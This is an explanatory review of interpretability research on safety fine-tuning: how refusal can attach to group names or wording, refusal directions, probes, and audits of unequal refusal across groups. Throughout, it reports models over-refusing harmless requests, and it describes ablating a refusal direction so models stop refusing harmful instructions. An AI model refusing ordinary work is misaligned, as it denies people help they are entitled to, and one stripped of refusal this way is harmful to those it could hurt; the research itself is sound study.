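# Using interpretability to find what safety fine-tuning changed in a language model

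## What can safety training change inside a model, and how could it learn the wrong cue?

Safety fine-tuning trains an existing language model further to refuse harmful requests or soften its answers to them. Developers do this mostly by collecting example requests with suitable replies. Training then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model produces similar replies. But the examples usually fit more than one rule. If most of the harmful requests in the data mention an ethnic or religious group, the model could learn to refuse harmful requests or to refuse requests that mention such groups, and it would behave the same way on most of the training data in either case.

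Interpretability research studies the internal workings of neural networks. Applied to safety fine-tuning, it tries to find out which concepts the training changed and which properties of a request, called cues, now lead the model to refuse. Cues can include intended harm, an alarming word, or the name of a group. A shortcut is a learned rule that relies on a cue that was merely correlated with harm in the training data. The most visible sign of a shortcut is over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests.

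### From base model to refusing model

A language model begins as a base model, pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may or may not answer a harmful request. The developer then fine-tunes it on supervised examples, each a prompt with a reply to imitate. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes the recipe for OLMo 3, an openly documented model from the Allen Institute for AI. The supervised stage has 2.1 million examples, of which 10,957, about half a percent, come from CoCoNot, one of the safety sets. Preference training follows, with 150,000 pairs of replies. Each pair has a better and a worse reply to the same prompt, and training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Many developers then add reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own replies, an automatic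 grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely.

Most of the drop in unsafe answers can come early in fine-tuning. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the released checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 on SORRY-Bench, a set of harmful requests. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of them. After supervised training, the instruction-following version did so for 3.0%. Preference training raised the rate again, and reinforcement learning brought it back down to 3.9%. A later stage can therefore undo part of an earlier stage's effect, so any before-and-after comparison depends on which checkpoints the researcher picks.

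All of these stages act on outputs. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's account of the training behind GPT-5, describes a reinforcement stage that scores each reply from 0 to 1 on helpfulness and on how well it keeps to the safety policy, then multiplies the two scores to get the reward. Both scores depend only on the prompt and the final reply, so the same refusal earns the same reward whether it rests on recognising harm or on matching a word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, states the general point: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

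Developers also try to teach the rule itself. In the supervised stage that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model practises reasoning from the text of the safety policy before it replies. Anthropic reported on its Alignment Science blog that demonstrations of good behaviour were often insufficient, and that its best results came from going further, for instance by teaching its model Claude to explain why some actions are better than others. Stating principles narrows the set of rules the model might learn but does not reduce it to one, and a small example shows why.

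### One thousand prompts, four rules

Suppose a safety training set has 500 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, and 500 harmless prompts, each paired with an answer. Of the harmful prompts, 450 name a group, compared with 50 of the harmless ones.

"Refuse if harmful" reproduces every reply. "Refuse if the prompt names a group" goes wrong on the 50 harmful prompts that name none and on the 50 harmless prompts that name one, so it reproduces 900 replies out of 1,000. "Refuse only if both hold" goes wrong only on the 50 harmful prompts without a group. There is also "refuse if either holds", which goes wrong only on the 50 harmless prompts with one. The rules part company on new requests:

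| Rule | Training replies it reproduces | "Which holidays do Somali families celebrate?" | "Write a note that will scare my neighbour into moving out." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse if harmful | 100% | answers | refuses |
| Refuse if the prompt names a group | 90% | refuses | answers |
| Refuse only if both hold | 95% | answers | answers |
| Refuse if either holds | 95% | refuses | refuses |

A model that follows the "both" rule would pass a test for over-refusal because it answers every harmless question, but it would also help with harmful requests that don't mention the target's group.

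All four rules fit 900 of the prompts perfectly, so those prompts cannot favour one rule over another, however often training repeats them. The evidence comes entirely from the 100 prompts that are harmful or have a group, but not both. The 50 harmful prompts with no group count against the "group" and "both" rules, and the 50 harmless prompts with a group count against the "group" and "either" rules.

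With clean data and long enough training, a model might settle on harm, the cue that fits perfectly, but it learns gradually and can rely on both cues along the way. In a logistic model with one weight for harm and one for group, both starting at zero, the first training step moves each weight in proportion to the number of refused prompts that have the cue minus the number of answered prompts that have it. That difference is 500 − 0 for harm and 450 − 50 for group, so the group weight moves four-fifths as far as the harm weight. Training pushes the group weight back down only later, once the remaining errors are concentrated in the 100 exceptional prompts. If training stops early, the model still depends partly on the group name.

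A language model is much more complicated than that, and a name is probably easier to detect than an intention, which would make the problem worse. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers some support from a real model. It tracked the probability of refusal while a small Qwen model went through safety fine-tuning, and found that over-refusal appeared in the early stages. It attributes this to refusal spreading to prompts that the model represents as similar to toxic ones.

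### Training data with this flaw

Lopsided data of this kind is an old problem. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, examined a well-known dataset of 159,686 comments used to train toxicity classifiers. Annotators had labelled 9.6% of all comments toxic, but 57.4% of the 868 that contained the word "gay". Classifiers trained on the dataset judged "She makes me happy to be gay" to be abusive. These were small classifiers that predate chat models, but their training data had the same statistical problem as the 1,000 prompts.

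Besides demographic cues, a model could learn to rely on a prompt's length or wording. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), which built safety data for many languages, had to mix in general instructions. Without them, the data would have paired short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could have learned to refuse short tasks. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) writes the signal in a prompt as a sum, φ(x) = φ_sem(x) + φ_surf(x), where φ_sem is the intent and φ_surf is the surface wording. It argues that when the example replies all open with the same stock refusal, training ties that opening to surface wording that harmless prompts also contain. The paper uses the sum as a way to think about the problem and does not claim that a network keeps the two parts separate.

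Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) write in *Chunky Post-Training* that training data demonstrates a behaviour but "rarely specifies the full boundary of when" it should occur. Their automated search found Claude Sonnet 4.5 refusing an ordinary programming request that contained the words "invoice" and "voucher", and GPT-5.1 refusing a legitimate educational question about the Holocaust. Both refusals look like shortcuts. Murray and colleagues concede that they could not directly observe which property of the prompt triggered the refusal, and this is roughly the limit of what testing from the outside can show.

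Safety training can teach a model to refuse harmless prompts that resemble the harmful ones it was trained on. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to remove the harm from harmful training prompts while keeping everything else. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help opening one legally. They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" version of Llama 3 to refuse the original harmful prompts. Its refusal rate on the harmless versions rose from 3.6% to 100%. When they added answered prompts from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and weighted them four to one, the rate was still 71%.

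Harmless prompts that shared the incidental wording of the harmful ones helped, and they are the counterpart of the 50 harmless prompts that name a group. Using 248 of them in place of about 22,000 prompts from Alpaca reduced refusals on a set of ordinary user questions from 57% to 21%, but the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8%. Xue and colleagues counted refusals by keyword, which is crude but probably doesn't account for differences this large.

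A few exceptional prompts can also push a model towards the wrong behaviour. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models to choose crews for trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They trained one model first on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice of crew. On test cases where the motives conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that put profit above the charter reduced this to 13%.

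In conversation, the two versions of the model endorsed the charter at about the same rate. So a principle taught in advance decided the ambiguous case, but a very small amount of contrary evidence overrode it. The setting is an invented game, so the 2% figure shouldn't be applied to safety data. The result still suggests that a labelling mistake among the 100 decisive prompts would do far more damage than one among the other 900, and that asking a model what rule it follows is a poor way to find out.

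### Representation change and readout change

If safety fine-tuning goes wrong and the model starts refusing the question about Somali holidays, at least two different changes inside the model could explain the refusal.

At every layer, a model computes a vector for each token, called an activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. For the token "Somali", the activation at a middle layer might encode that the word is a nationality and that it appears in a question. Later layers take in these vectors and add to them, and the model uses the last layer's activation to choose the next word. Somewhere in these layers, the model forms something like an estimate of harm, and some mechanism turns that estimate into a refusal.

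In a representation change, training alters how the model encodes a concept. The estimate of harm might now rise whenever a prompt names a group:

estimate = harm + k × group, and refusal score = a × estimate

In a readout change, the encoding stays as it was and training alters how strongly an encoded concept drives the output. The estimate of harm is still sound, but the group's name has acquired its own route to refusal:

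refusal score = a × harm + b × group

If b equals a × k, the two models refuse exactly the same prompts, so no behavioural test can distinguish them, but they need different repairs. After a readout change, an engineer can set b to zero by cutting or retraining the stray route, without affecting the refusal of harmful requests. After a representation change, there is no separate route to cut, and lowering a would also weaken the refusal of harmful requests. The layers that form the estimate therefore need retraining on data in which harm and group are uncorrelated.

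*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied image classifiers that seemed to depend heavily on irrelevant properties, such as a picture's background. Many of them had also learned the intended properties but gave the irrelevant ones too much weight in the final layer. Retraining only this readout layer fixed much of the problem.

For language models, the best measurement of the distinction comes from training that erodes refusal. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on innocuous data such as general instructions and school mathematics, producing 138 new models. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. A refusal rate cannot show whether such a model no longer distinguishes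 harmful requests from harmless ones, or still does but acts on the difference less.

To find out, Cao and colleagues used probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Each of their probes computes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, which is high for harmful requests and low for harmless ones. They fitted the probes on the original models and applied them unchanged to the new ones. This matters because a probe refitted on the new models would only show that the information is still present in some form.

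At the last token of the request, the frozen probes worked as well as before in all 138 models. The chance that a random harmful request scored above a random harmless one never fell below 99.87%, even though one of the models complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. The change appeared slightly later, at the end of the fixed text that introduces the assistant's turn, just before the model produces its first word. At that point, in the models with weakened refusal, harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and the separation between the two kinds had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size, compared with 87% in models that had kept their refusals.

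By this measurement, the models still encoded harm but acted on it less, which is a readout change. However, as Cao and colleagues note, a probe shows what the activations contain, not necessarily what the model uses. Their result also concerns the loss of refusal under ordinary fine-tuning, so safety training, which instills refusal, could still alter representations.

### Directions, interventions and features

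The most common way to find a concept in activations is to subtract one average from another. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each kind, μ_harmful and μ_harmless, at a given layer and token position. The difference is a direction:

r = μ_harmful − μ_harmless

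If each activation had only two numbers, averages of (3, 1) and (1, 1) would give r = (3, 1) − (1, 1) = (2, 0). The averages differ only in the first number.

A direction by itself is a correlation. Ablation tests whether behaviour depends on it, by removing from every activation x whatever part lies along r. If r̂ is r rescaled to length one, then

x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

In the toy case, this turns (3, 1) into (0, 1). When Arditi and colleagues ablated the direction in 13 open chat models, the models largely stopped refusing harmful instructions. In the opposite test, steering, researchers add the direction (x′ = x + r) and observe what behaviour appears. Under steering, a Gemma model that had listed the health benefits of yoga refused to do so, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

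Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. Suppose a model refuses "Which holidays do Somali families celebrate?" but answers the same question about Danish families. A researcher runs both prompts, copies the activation at one layer and token from the Danish run into the Somali run, and lets the model continue. If the model now answers, the activation that was replaced carried something that caused the refusal. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the difference arises.

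These methods need a researcher who already has a concept or a contrast in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a way of finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. It is a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary:

x ≈ x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each dᵢ is a dictionary vector, called a feature, and zᵢ is how strongly it is active on this input. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues set out, training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(|z₁| + … + |zₘ|). The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the λ term pushes most of the z values to zero. Researchers label a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it. The activation at "Somali" might be reconstructed as 3.2 times a nationality feature plus 1.5 times an East Africa feature, with thousands of others at zero. The labels are guesses, and Barez and colleagues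 warn that many features may have no causal role in the model. A crosscoder trains one dictionary of this kind on two models at once.

### Three requirements for a convincing finding

Showing that safety training attached refusal to the wrong cue requires comparing the model before and after that training, varying the cue independently of harm, and running a causal test.

Arditi and colleagues found that the refusal direction is already present in base models, so finding it in a safety-tuned model does not show that safety training put it there. However, *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) reports that later training changes the direction, and that the base model's version has only limited effect in the trained model. Some of the structure therefore seems to be inherited and some new, and telling them apart requires comparing the two models.

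Even that comparison is easy to get wrong. Researchers usually give the trained model its chat template, the fixed text around a user's message, but give the base model raw text, so the measured difference reflects formatting as well as safety training. In *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, Nakamura (2026) gave both versions of three models the same template, and the number of dimensions that the change appeared to occupy fell by a factor of 2.0 to 3.9. To identify the change that concerned safety, Nakamura also had to subtract the average shift on harmless control prompts. This raised the cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) between the main direction of change and the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues from 0.18–0.39 to 0.50–0.86.

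Subtracting controls does not help if the controls differ from the harmful prompts in more than harm. Return to the 1,000 prompts, and suppose that harm adds a vector u to the activation and a group's name adds a vector v. Of the harmful prompts 90% name a group, and of the harmless ones 10%, so the difference of means is

r = u + (0.9 − 0.1) v = u + 0.8 v

Nearly half of this supposed harm direction reflects the presence of group names. A researcher can fix this by including group names equally often in harmful and harmless prompts, so that the second term vanishes. Zhang and colleagues describe test sets that do this with templates, which repeat the same sentence with a different identity term each time.

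The size of a change is a poor guide to its causal importance. In Llama 3.1, Nakamura found that removing the second-largest direction of change left refusal almost unchanged. Removing the three largest directions cut refusals of harmful prompts from 97% to 80% in Llama and from 99% to zero in Gemma 2. Removing three random directions did almost nothing in either model. Without that control, the drop in Llama would be hard to interpret.

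However, ablating a confounded direction cannot show which cue the model relies on. Ablating u + 0.8v would weaken refusal even in a model that relies on harm alone, because u is part of the mixture. To learn whether the group's name affects refusal, a researcher has to estimate v from prompts that differ only in the name, ablate it, and check harmless and harmful prompts separately. If the model then answers the question about Somali holidays but still refuses to frighten the neighbour, the name was causing it to refuse the harmless question. The same test on the base model, or on a checkpoint from just before the safety data, would show whether safety training was responsible.

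## Do models refuse differently depending on which group a request mentions?

The simplest way to test whether a group's name affects refusal is to change only the name. A researcher writes a template such as "Which holidays do ___ families celebrate?", fills the gap with different groups, and compares how often the model refuses. Researchers call this counterfactual group substitution. Because the prompts are otherwise identical, a consistent difference in refusal must come from the name or what it implies.

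The method can catch two errors. If the requests are harmless, a higher refusal rate for one group means the model withholds ordinary help on that subject. If the requests are harmful, a lower refusal rate for one group means the model gives that group less protection. A model can make one error without the other, as with the "both" rule in the example of the 1,000 prompts.

### Harmful requests with only the group changed

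In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) tested harmful requests. From WildGuardMix, a public collection of mostly synthetic prompts, they took requests for demeaning text that could target any group, such as a blog post arguing that some group doesn't deserve education or healthcare, and turned them into 800 templates. They filled in each template once for each of 41 groups (five genders, five sexual orientations, ten religions and 21 nationalities), which made 32,800 prompts.

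Khorramrouz and Levy sent the prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. They tested Gemini twice, once with its adjustable safety filter off and once with it set to block content that was very probably unsafe. They sorted the replies into compliance, refusal and partial refusal, in which the model does the task but adds a disclaimer or an ethical warning. A search for stock phrases identified about 72% of the replies as refusals. Each model then classified its own remaining replies, guided by a few worked examples.

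Two human annotators checked 500 of these labels. The procedure's F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses, was 98% for refusals but only about 55% each for compliance and partial refusal. The refusal rates are therefore much more trustworthy than the split between the other two classes.

Every model refused requests against some groups more often than others, which Khorramrouz and Levy call selective refusal. Among religious groups, all the models refused most often when the target was Jews or Muslims and least often when it was Taoists. Writing "Jewish people" instead of "Jews" made no significant difference. Mexicans were among the three nationalities with the most refusals in every model, while Americans, Canadians and the French were consistently among those with the fewest. Gemini and Llama complied least with requests against transgender women and transgender men, and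 most with requests against men and women. Other differences varied by developer. GPT-4o also often refused requests against Chinese people and Iranians, and Llama often refused those against Ethiopians and Congolese people.

GPT-4o showed no significant difference between genders. The paper gives the p-value as 0.087 in one place and 0.209 in another. Both are above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the published test statistic matches 0.209. Converted to Cramér's V, which measures association from 0 to 1, the gender effect is about 0.04 in GPT-4o and 0.33 in Llama. But the test treats all replies as independent, even though the same 800 templates recur for every group. Comparing replies template by template would detect smaller differences. The result shows that any gender gap in GPT-4o is small but does not rule one out.

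Khorramrouz and Levy also combined groups, using 24 pairs and 400 of the templates. The refusal rate for a pair typically fell between the rates for its two groups. If each name separately made refusal more likely, requests against Mexican transgender men would be refused more often than requests against Mexicans or against transgender men. However, adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion with few refusals often raised the rate well above the rate for that nationality or religion alone, and in GPT-4o some of these combinations also exceeded the rate for transgender people. The effects of the names therefore don't simply add up, which is a reason to doubt that a single "group" quantity inside a model drives refusal.

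### Harmless requests that models refuse

Röttger and colleagues created XSTest in 2023 to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe prompts that look like dangerous ones, along with 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. The safe prompts include words with two meanings, figurative language, definitions and questions about historical events. One asks how to kill a Python process, a running computer program. Llama 2 refused with the explanation that it could not help to harm any living being, "including a Python process".

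Fifty of the safe prompts concern discrimination, and half of those pair a real form of discrimination with a nonsense group. The other 25 are too few to compare one real group with another, so researchers had to build their own tests for that.

Chehbouni, Roshan and colleagues (2024), in *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms*, tested this with first names and surnames. They took stereotypes from ToxiGen, a dataset of hateful and neutral statements about minorities, and wrote harmless sentences for the model to complete, such as "[NAME] got into the plane to". These touched on the stereotypes without mentioning any group. They ran 1,792 prompts three times on each of four Llama models and labelled all 21,504 replies by hand.

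Llama 2-Chat completed the sentence with a flight to Hawaii when the name was John, but refused when it was Mohammed, on the grounds that references to violent acts were inappropriate. The 7-billion-parameter model refused 22% of prompts with Muslim names and 2% of those with White American names. The 13-billion model refused 27% and 4%, and the 70-billion model 40% and 26%. Llama 2-Chat also refused more often for Mohammed, Khadija and Fatima than for less common Muslim names such as Shaheen and Jafar, so it was responding to particular names as well as to religion.

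The models are old, but the design is unusually informative. The sentence about the plane is harmless whichever group is boarding, so a difference in harm cannot explain the difference in refusal.

### An audit of both errors

Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both errors in the same models. Their audit appeared in May 2026 and covers 21 open-weight models and more than seven million replies. It is newer than its subjects, which run from Llama 2 to Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5 and small versions of DeepSeek-R1, so nothing in it postdates early 2025. Two language models acted as judges and labelled each reply as a refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. From these labels Al Hasan and Biswas computed two rates:

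over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless prompt)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe reply | toxic prompt)

Across the 21 models, over-refusal and harmful compliance were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03), so a model that refuses a lot is not necessarily safe. On OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless prompts that look risky, Qwen 2.5 7B had 0.8% over-refusal and 0.2% harmful compliance. Airavata, a model developed for India, refused 41% of the harmless prompts and still gave unsafe replies to 12% of the toxic ones.

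On XSTest, Al Hasan and Biswas report over-refusal rates of 9.8% for Llama 2 7B, 4.2% for Llama 3 8B and 0.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These percentages give whole numbers of prompts only if they are calculated over all 450 prompts, so the rates among the 250 safe prompts are probably almost twice as high, with the models ranked in the same order.

The evidence comes from about 251,000 ToxiGen statements on 13 groups. Half of the statements are toxic. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of the harmless statements overall, but 16.3% of those about Jews and 11.5% of those about Latinos. In one case, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a writer who was proud of being Jewish, on the grounds that its response might seem discriminatory.

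Unlike Khorramrouz and Levy's templates, these statements differ from group to group in more than the name. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for one such difference, the share of statements that are toxic. Suppose a model refuses half of all toxic statements and a tenth of all harmless ones, whatever the group. If 60% of the statements about one group are toxic and 40% of those about another, the model will refuse 34% of the first set and 26% of the second, an eight-point gap that has nothing to do with the names. Al Hasan and Biswas therefore recalculate each group's refusal rate as if every group had the same share of toxic statements. The correction never exceeded 1.2 percentage points for the Llama 3 and 3.1 models. It would not remove a gap that arose because the harmless statements about Jews sounded more alarming than those about other groups.

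For the opposite error, too little protection, the table gives the percentage of toxic statements that received an unsafe reply:

| Model | Black people | Jews | Muslims | Women | Mental disability | Physical disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Jais 7B | 2.00 | 2.54 | 1.37 | 3.80 | 2.52 | 2.08 |
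| Airavata 7B | 3.00 | 3.69 | 3.95 | 4.58 | 8.99 | 3.95 |

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect people with disabilities less than prominent racial and religious groups. Their results clearly support this only for mental disability in Airavata. Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 complied less often with harmful requests mentioning either kind of disability than with those mentioning Jews or women.

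Most of these differences are also tiny. Each group has roughly 10,000 toxic statements, so a rate of 0.20% means about 20 replies. The choice of judge matters far more, since one judge put Llama 3.1's overall harmful compliance at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. Across models, the judges agreed closely about over-refusal (r = 0.99) but not about harmful compliance (r = 0.36). The audit is good evidence that some models refuse harmless statements about some groups too often, but weak evidence about which groups get too little protection.

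Over-refusal can also change quickly between releases. On ToxiGen, it was 6.6% for Llama 2 7B, 17.1% for Llama 3 8B, 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures are hard to reconcile with Al Hasan and Biswas's description of behaviour within a model family as stable. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B have nearly the same architecture, so the difference in their over-refusal probably comes from training.

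The evidence for more recent systems is less direct. *Hearsay* (July 2026) asked models to diagnose patients from a missing medical image and varied the description of the patient. In six of nine combinations of model and image type, the description affected whether the model declined or invented a diagnosis. The strength of this association (Cramér's V) was 0.92 for Claude on skin images and between 0.21 and 0.40 for GPT-5.4. Declining was the right response because the image was missing, not because the request was harmful.

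*Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested whether refusals depend on who is asking. On political topics, Llama models' refusal rates differed by 8 to 17 percentage points with the user's stated ideology or race, but only 2 to 6 points with gender, age or education. Claude Haiku 5.5's refusal rate varied sharply by topic and was 72% on abortion but 4.5% on Gaza. So demographic descriptions still influence whether some recent models refuse, but neither study tested requests that target a group.

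### Why common bias scores miss unequal refusal

Standard bias tests can miss these differences in refusal. They score the text of a model's replies, and many discard refusals first because there is nothing in them to score. In *Refusal Is Not Scored* (November 2026), Kashif, Sadek and colleagues examined what discarding refusals leaves out. They gave three small models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, in situations such as renting a room or sharing a workplace. Two of the models never refused. Llama 3.1 8B refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. On a second set of prompts, which asked what action to take, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans.

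Kashif and colleagues then put the refusals back and scored all the replies with seven tools: two word lists, a toxicity classifier and four language models acting as judges. None of the tools identified the unequal refusals as a harm. For those that could distinguish biased from unbiased replies, including the refusals mostly made the treatment of North Koreans look better, because a polite refusal contains no biased language. On the first set of prompts, one word list rated replies about North Koreans 2.16 times as biased as replies about Americans when refusals were excluded, and 1.95 times as biased when they were included.

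The other word list, HurtLex, did seem to show the gap, but Kashif and colleagues traced this to the software splitting "can't" into "can" and "t". HurtLex includes "can", so every refusal counted as offensive. The effect disappeared when they deleted that entry.

Better judges would not solve the problem, because each judge scores one reply at a time and unequal refusal is a difference between two rates. One judge sometimes described a refusal as unequal service, but it applied the same reasoning to refusals about Americans. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias score. This requires a filter that detects refusals reliably. Their first filter missed 20 refusals about North Koreans because the replies used a curly apostrophe, and this error lowered the ratio on the second set from 1.76 to 1.15.

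The refusals all come from one small model, and those involving North Korea are hard to interpret because the model may have learned to be cautious about sanctions. The argument about the scoring tools still holds despite both limitations.

### Where the association could come from

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues traced false alarms in toxicity classifiers to identity words that appeared disproportionately in toxic comments. Sap and colleagues showed in 2019 that the labels can be skewed too, since annotators were more likely to call tweets in African American English offensive. If a developer uses such a classifier to select training examples or grade a model's replies, the model could learn the same errors.

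The safety data itself is the more direct source, but few people have audited it for group names. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected more than 8,600 refusals from public training datasets and sorted them by reason. Some requests were for things a model should not do, such as revealing private information, and others were for things it could not do, such as producing an image. The categories don't record which group a request mentions, so we can't use them to tell whether the data resembles the 1,000 prompts.

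In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined group names as part of an audit of Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used public collection of preference pairs. For the helpfulness part, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the more helpful of two replies. For the harmlessness part, they tried to provoke harmful replies and marked the more harmful one. "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the harmlessness prompts, and "old", "young" and "American" more often in the helpfulness prompts.

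The preferred replies were also poor examples of refusal. Of 4,200 that the researchers labelled by hand, only 11.8% declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed to produce a sensible answer, and 43.7% were harmful but less so than the alternative. Training on these pairs gives a model a weak signal about what harm is, so the model is more likely to rely on other differences between the prompts.

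To see what models learn from the data, the researchers trained three older base models (GPT-2 large, Pythia 2.8B and OPT 2.7B) on three versions of it: the helpfulness part alone, the full dataset, and the full dataset without any prompt that contained one of 50 identity terms. They tested the results on XSTest:

| Base model | Training data | Refused safe prompts | Refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
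| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full | 33.7% | 61.2% |
| GPT-2 large | Identity terms removed | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Identity terms removed | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full | 26.0% | 62.5% |
| OPT 2.7B | Identity terms removed | 21.4% | 59.3% |

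The harmlessness data caused the refusals, including the unwanted ones. To compare groups, the researchers substituted each of the 50 identity terms into XSTest's 50 safe prompts about discrimination, which made 2,500 prompts. GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused 92% of the prompts with "African American" and 88% of those with "Hispanic", but 30% with "young" and 20% with "older". These differences broadly followed the imbalance in the training data. Removing the identity terms from training lowered refusal for almost every term.

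Of these studies, this one comes closest to observing a shortcut as it forms, but its filtering experiment lacks a control model trained after deleting the same number of safety prompts at random. Deleting prompts with identity terms also deletes much of the safety data, and refusal of unsafe prompts fell along with refusal of safe ones, except in Pythia, where refusal of safe prompts didn't fall at all. The researchers also detected refusals by matching phrases such as "I'm sorry". The data had taught the models to apologise for not understanding, so some of the responses counted as refusals probably expressed confusion instead.

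### What refusal rates leave open

If a chat model refuses more requests about Muslims than about Christians, it may have learned to do so in safety training, or it may have learned the underlying association in pretraining. Llama 1, which had received much less safety work than Llama 2-Chat, refused none of the prompts with names and gave harmful completions to 6% of them. In one completion, Esther did not understand the language because she was a woman and a Jew. A model can evidently learn such stereotypes without safety training, which may have turned an existing association into a refusal. But Llama 1 and Llama 2 come from separate pretraining runs, and Chehbouni and colleagues gave them differently formatted prompts, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of safety training.

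A separate filter could also be responsible, particularly for models available only through a company's servers. Khorramrouz and Levy got similar results when they switched on Gemini's adjustable filter, which suggests that this filter isn't the cause, but Google may run others. Al Hasan and Biswas avoided the problem by running the models on their own hardware.

Some differences in how models refuse harmful requests may also reflect real differences in harm. One of Khorramrouz and Levy's templates asks for a news report that blames a group for global conflicts. That accusation has a long and violent history against Jews and almost none against Taoists, so a developer might reasonably want a model to be stricter about the first. Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how the severity of a request changes with its target, so their results show that the group's name matters, but not that every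 difference is a mistake. Differences in harm can't explain the result for the harmless sentence about Mohammed and the plane, which makes over-refusal the better place to look for shortcuts.

None of the audits of released chat models compares the same model before and after safety training. The experiment with the Helpful and Harmless dataset compares models trained with and without safety data, but all of them have fewer than three billion parameters. It also measures only behaviour, so it cannot show whether the data caused a representation change or a readout change. Distinguishing the two requires examining the activations, as researchers have done for race in Llama 3. Tracing the refusals to individual training pairs requires data attribution.

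## Can a probe tell harm from the words that usually accompany it?

A probe is the simplest tool for examining activations. If a probe for harm gave different readings before and after safety training, the training might have changed how the model represents harm. But harmful requests tend to contain alarming words and follow certain phrasing patterns, and a probe can learn to detect these features instead of harm, just as a model can learn a shortcut.

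### How a linear probe works

A linear probe converts a weighted sum of the numbers in an activation x into a probability:

p(harmful) = σ(w · x + b), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

To train it, a researcher runs harmful and harmless prompts through the model and records one activation for each, usually at the last token. The model itself does not change. With y = 1 for harmful prompts and y = 0 for harmless ones, logistic regression chooses the w and b that minimise

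−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The sum penalises confident mistakes, and the λ term keeps the weights small. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts held out from training. Besides accuracy, many papers report the AUROC, the chance that a random harmful prompt scores above a random harmless one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing, and it doesn't depend on the threshold for calling a prompt harmful.

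High held-out accuracy doesn't show which cue the probe uses. Suppose harm adds a vector u to the activation, and alarming wording adds a vector v at right angles to u. Suppose also that every harmful prompt in the dataset has alarming wording and no harmless prompt does. Training then finds the direction w = u + v. If u has length 1 and v has length 2, harm alone raises the score by 1, wording alone by 4, and both together by 5. With the threshold at 2.5, the probe classifies every held-out prompt correctly, but it would flag a harmless request in alarming words (4) and miss a harmful request in plain words (1).

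Researchers still sometimes treat a probe's high score as a fact about the model. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) reports that probes on Llama 3.1 8B reached F1 scores of 99% on one dataset and 83% and 84% on two others. It concludes that the model contains safety information in "linearly separable form". But its probes had 12.6 million parameters, whereas a linear probe on one activation of that model has 4,097, so the scores don't even show that the information is linearly separable.

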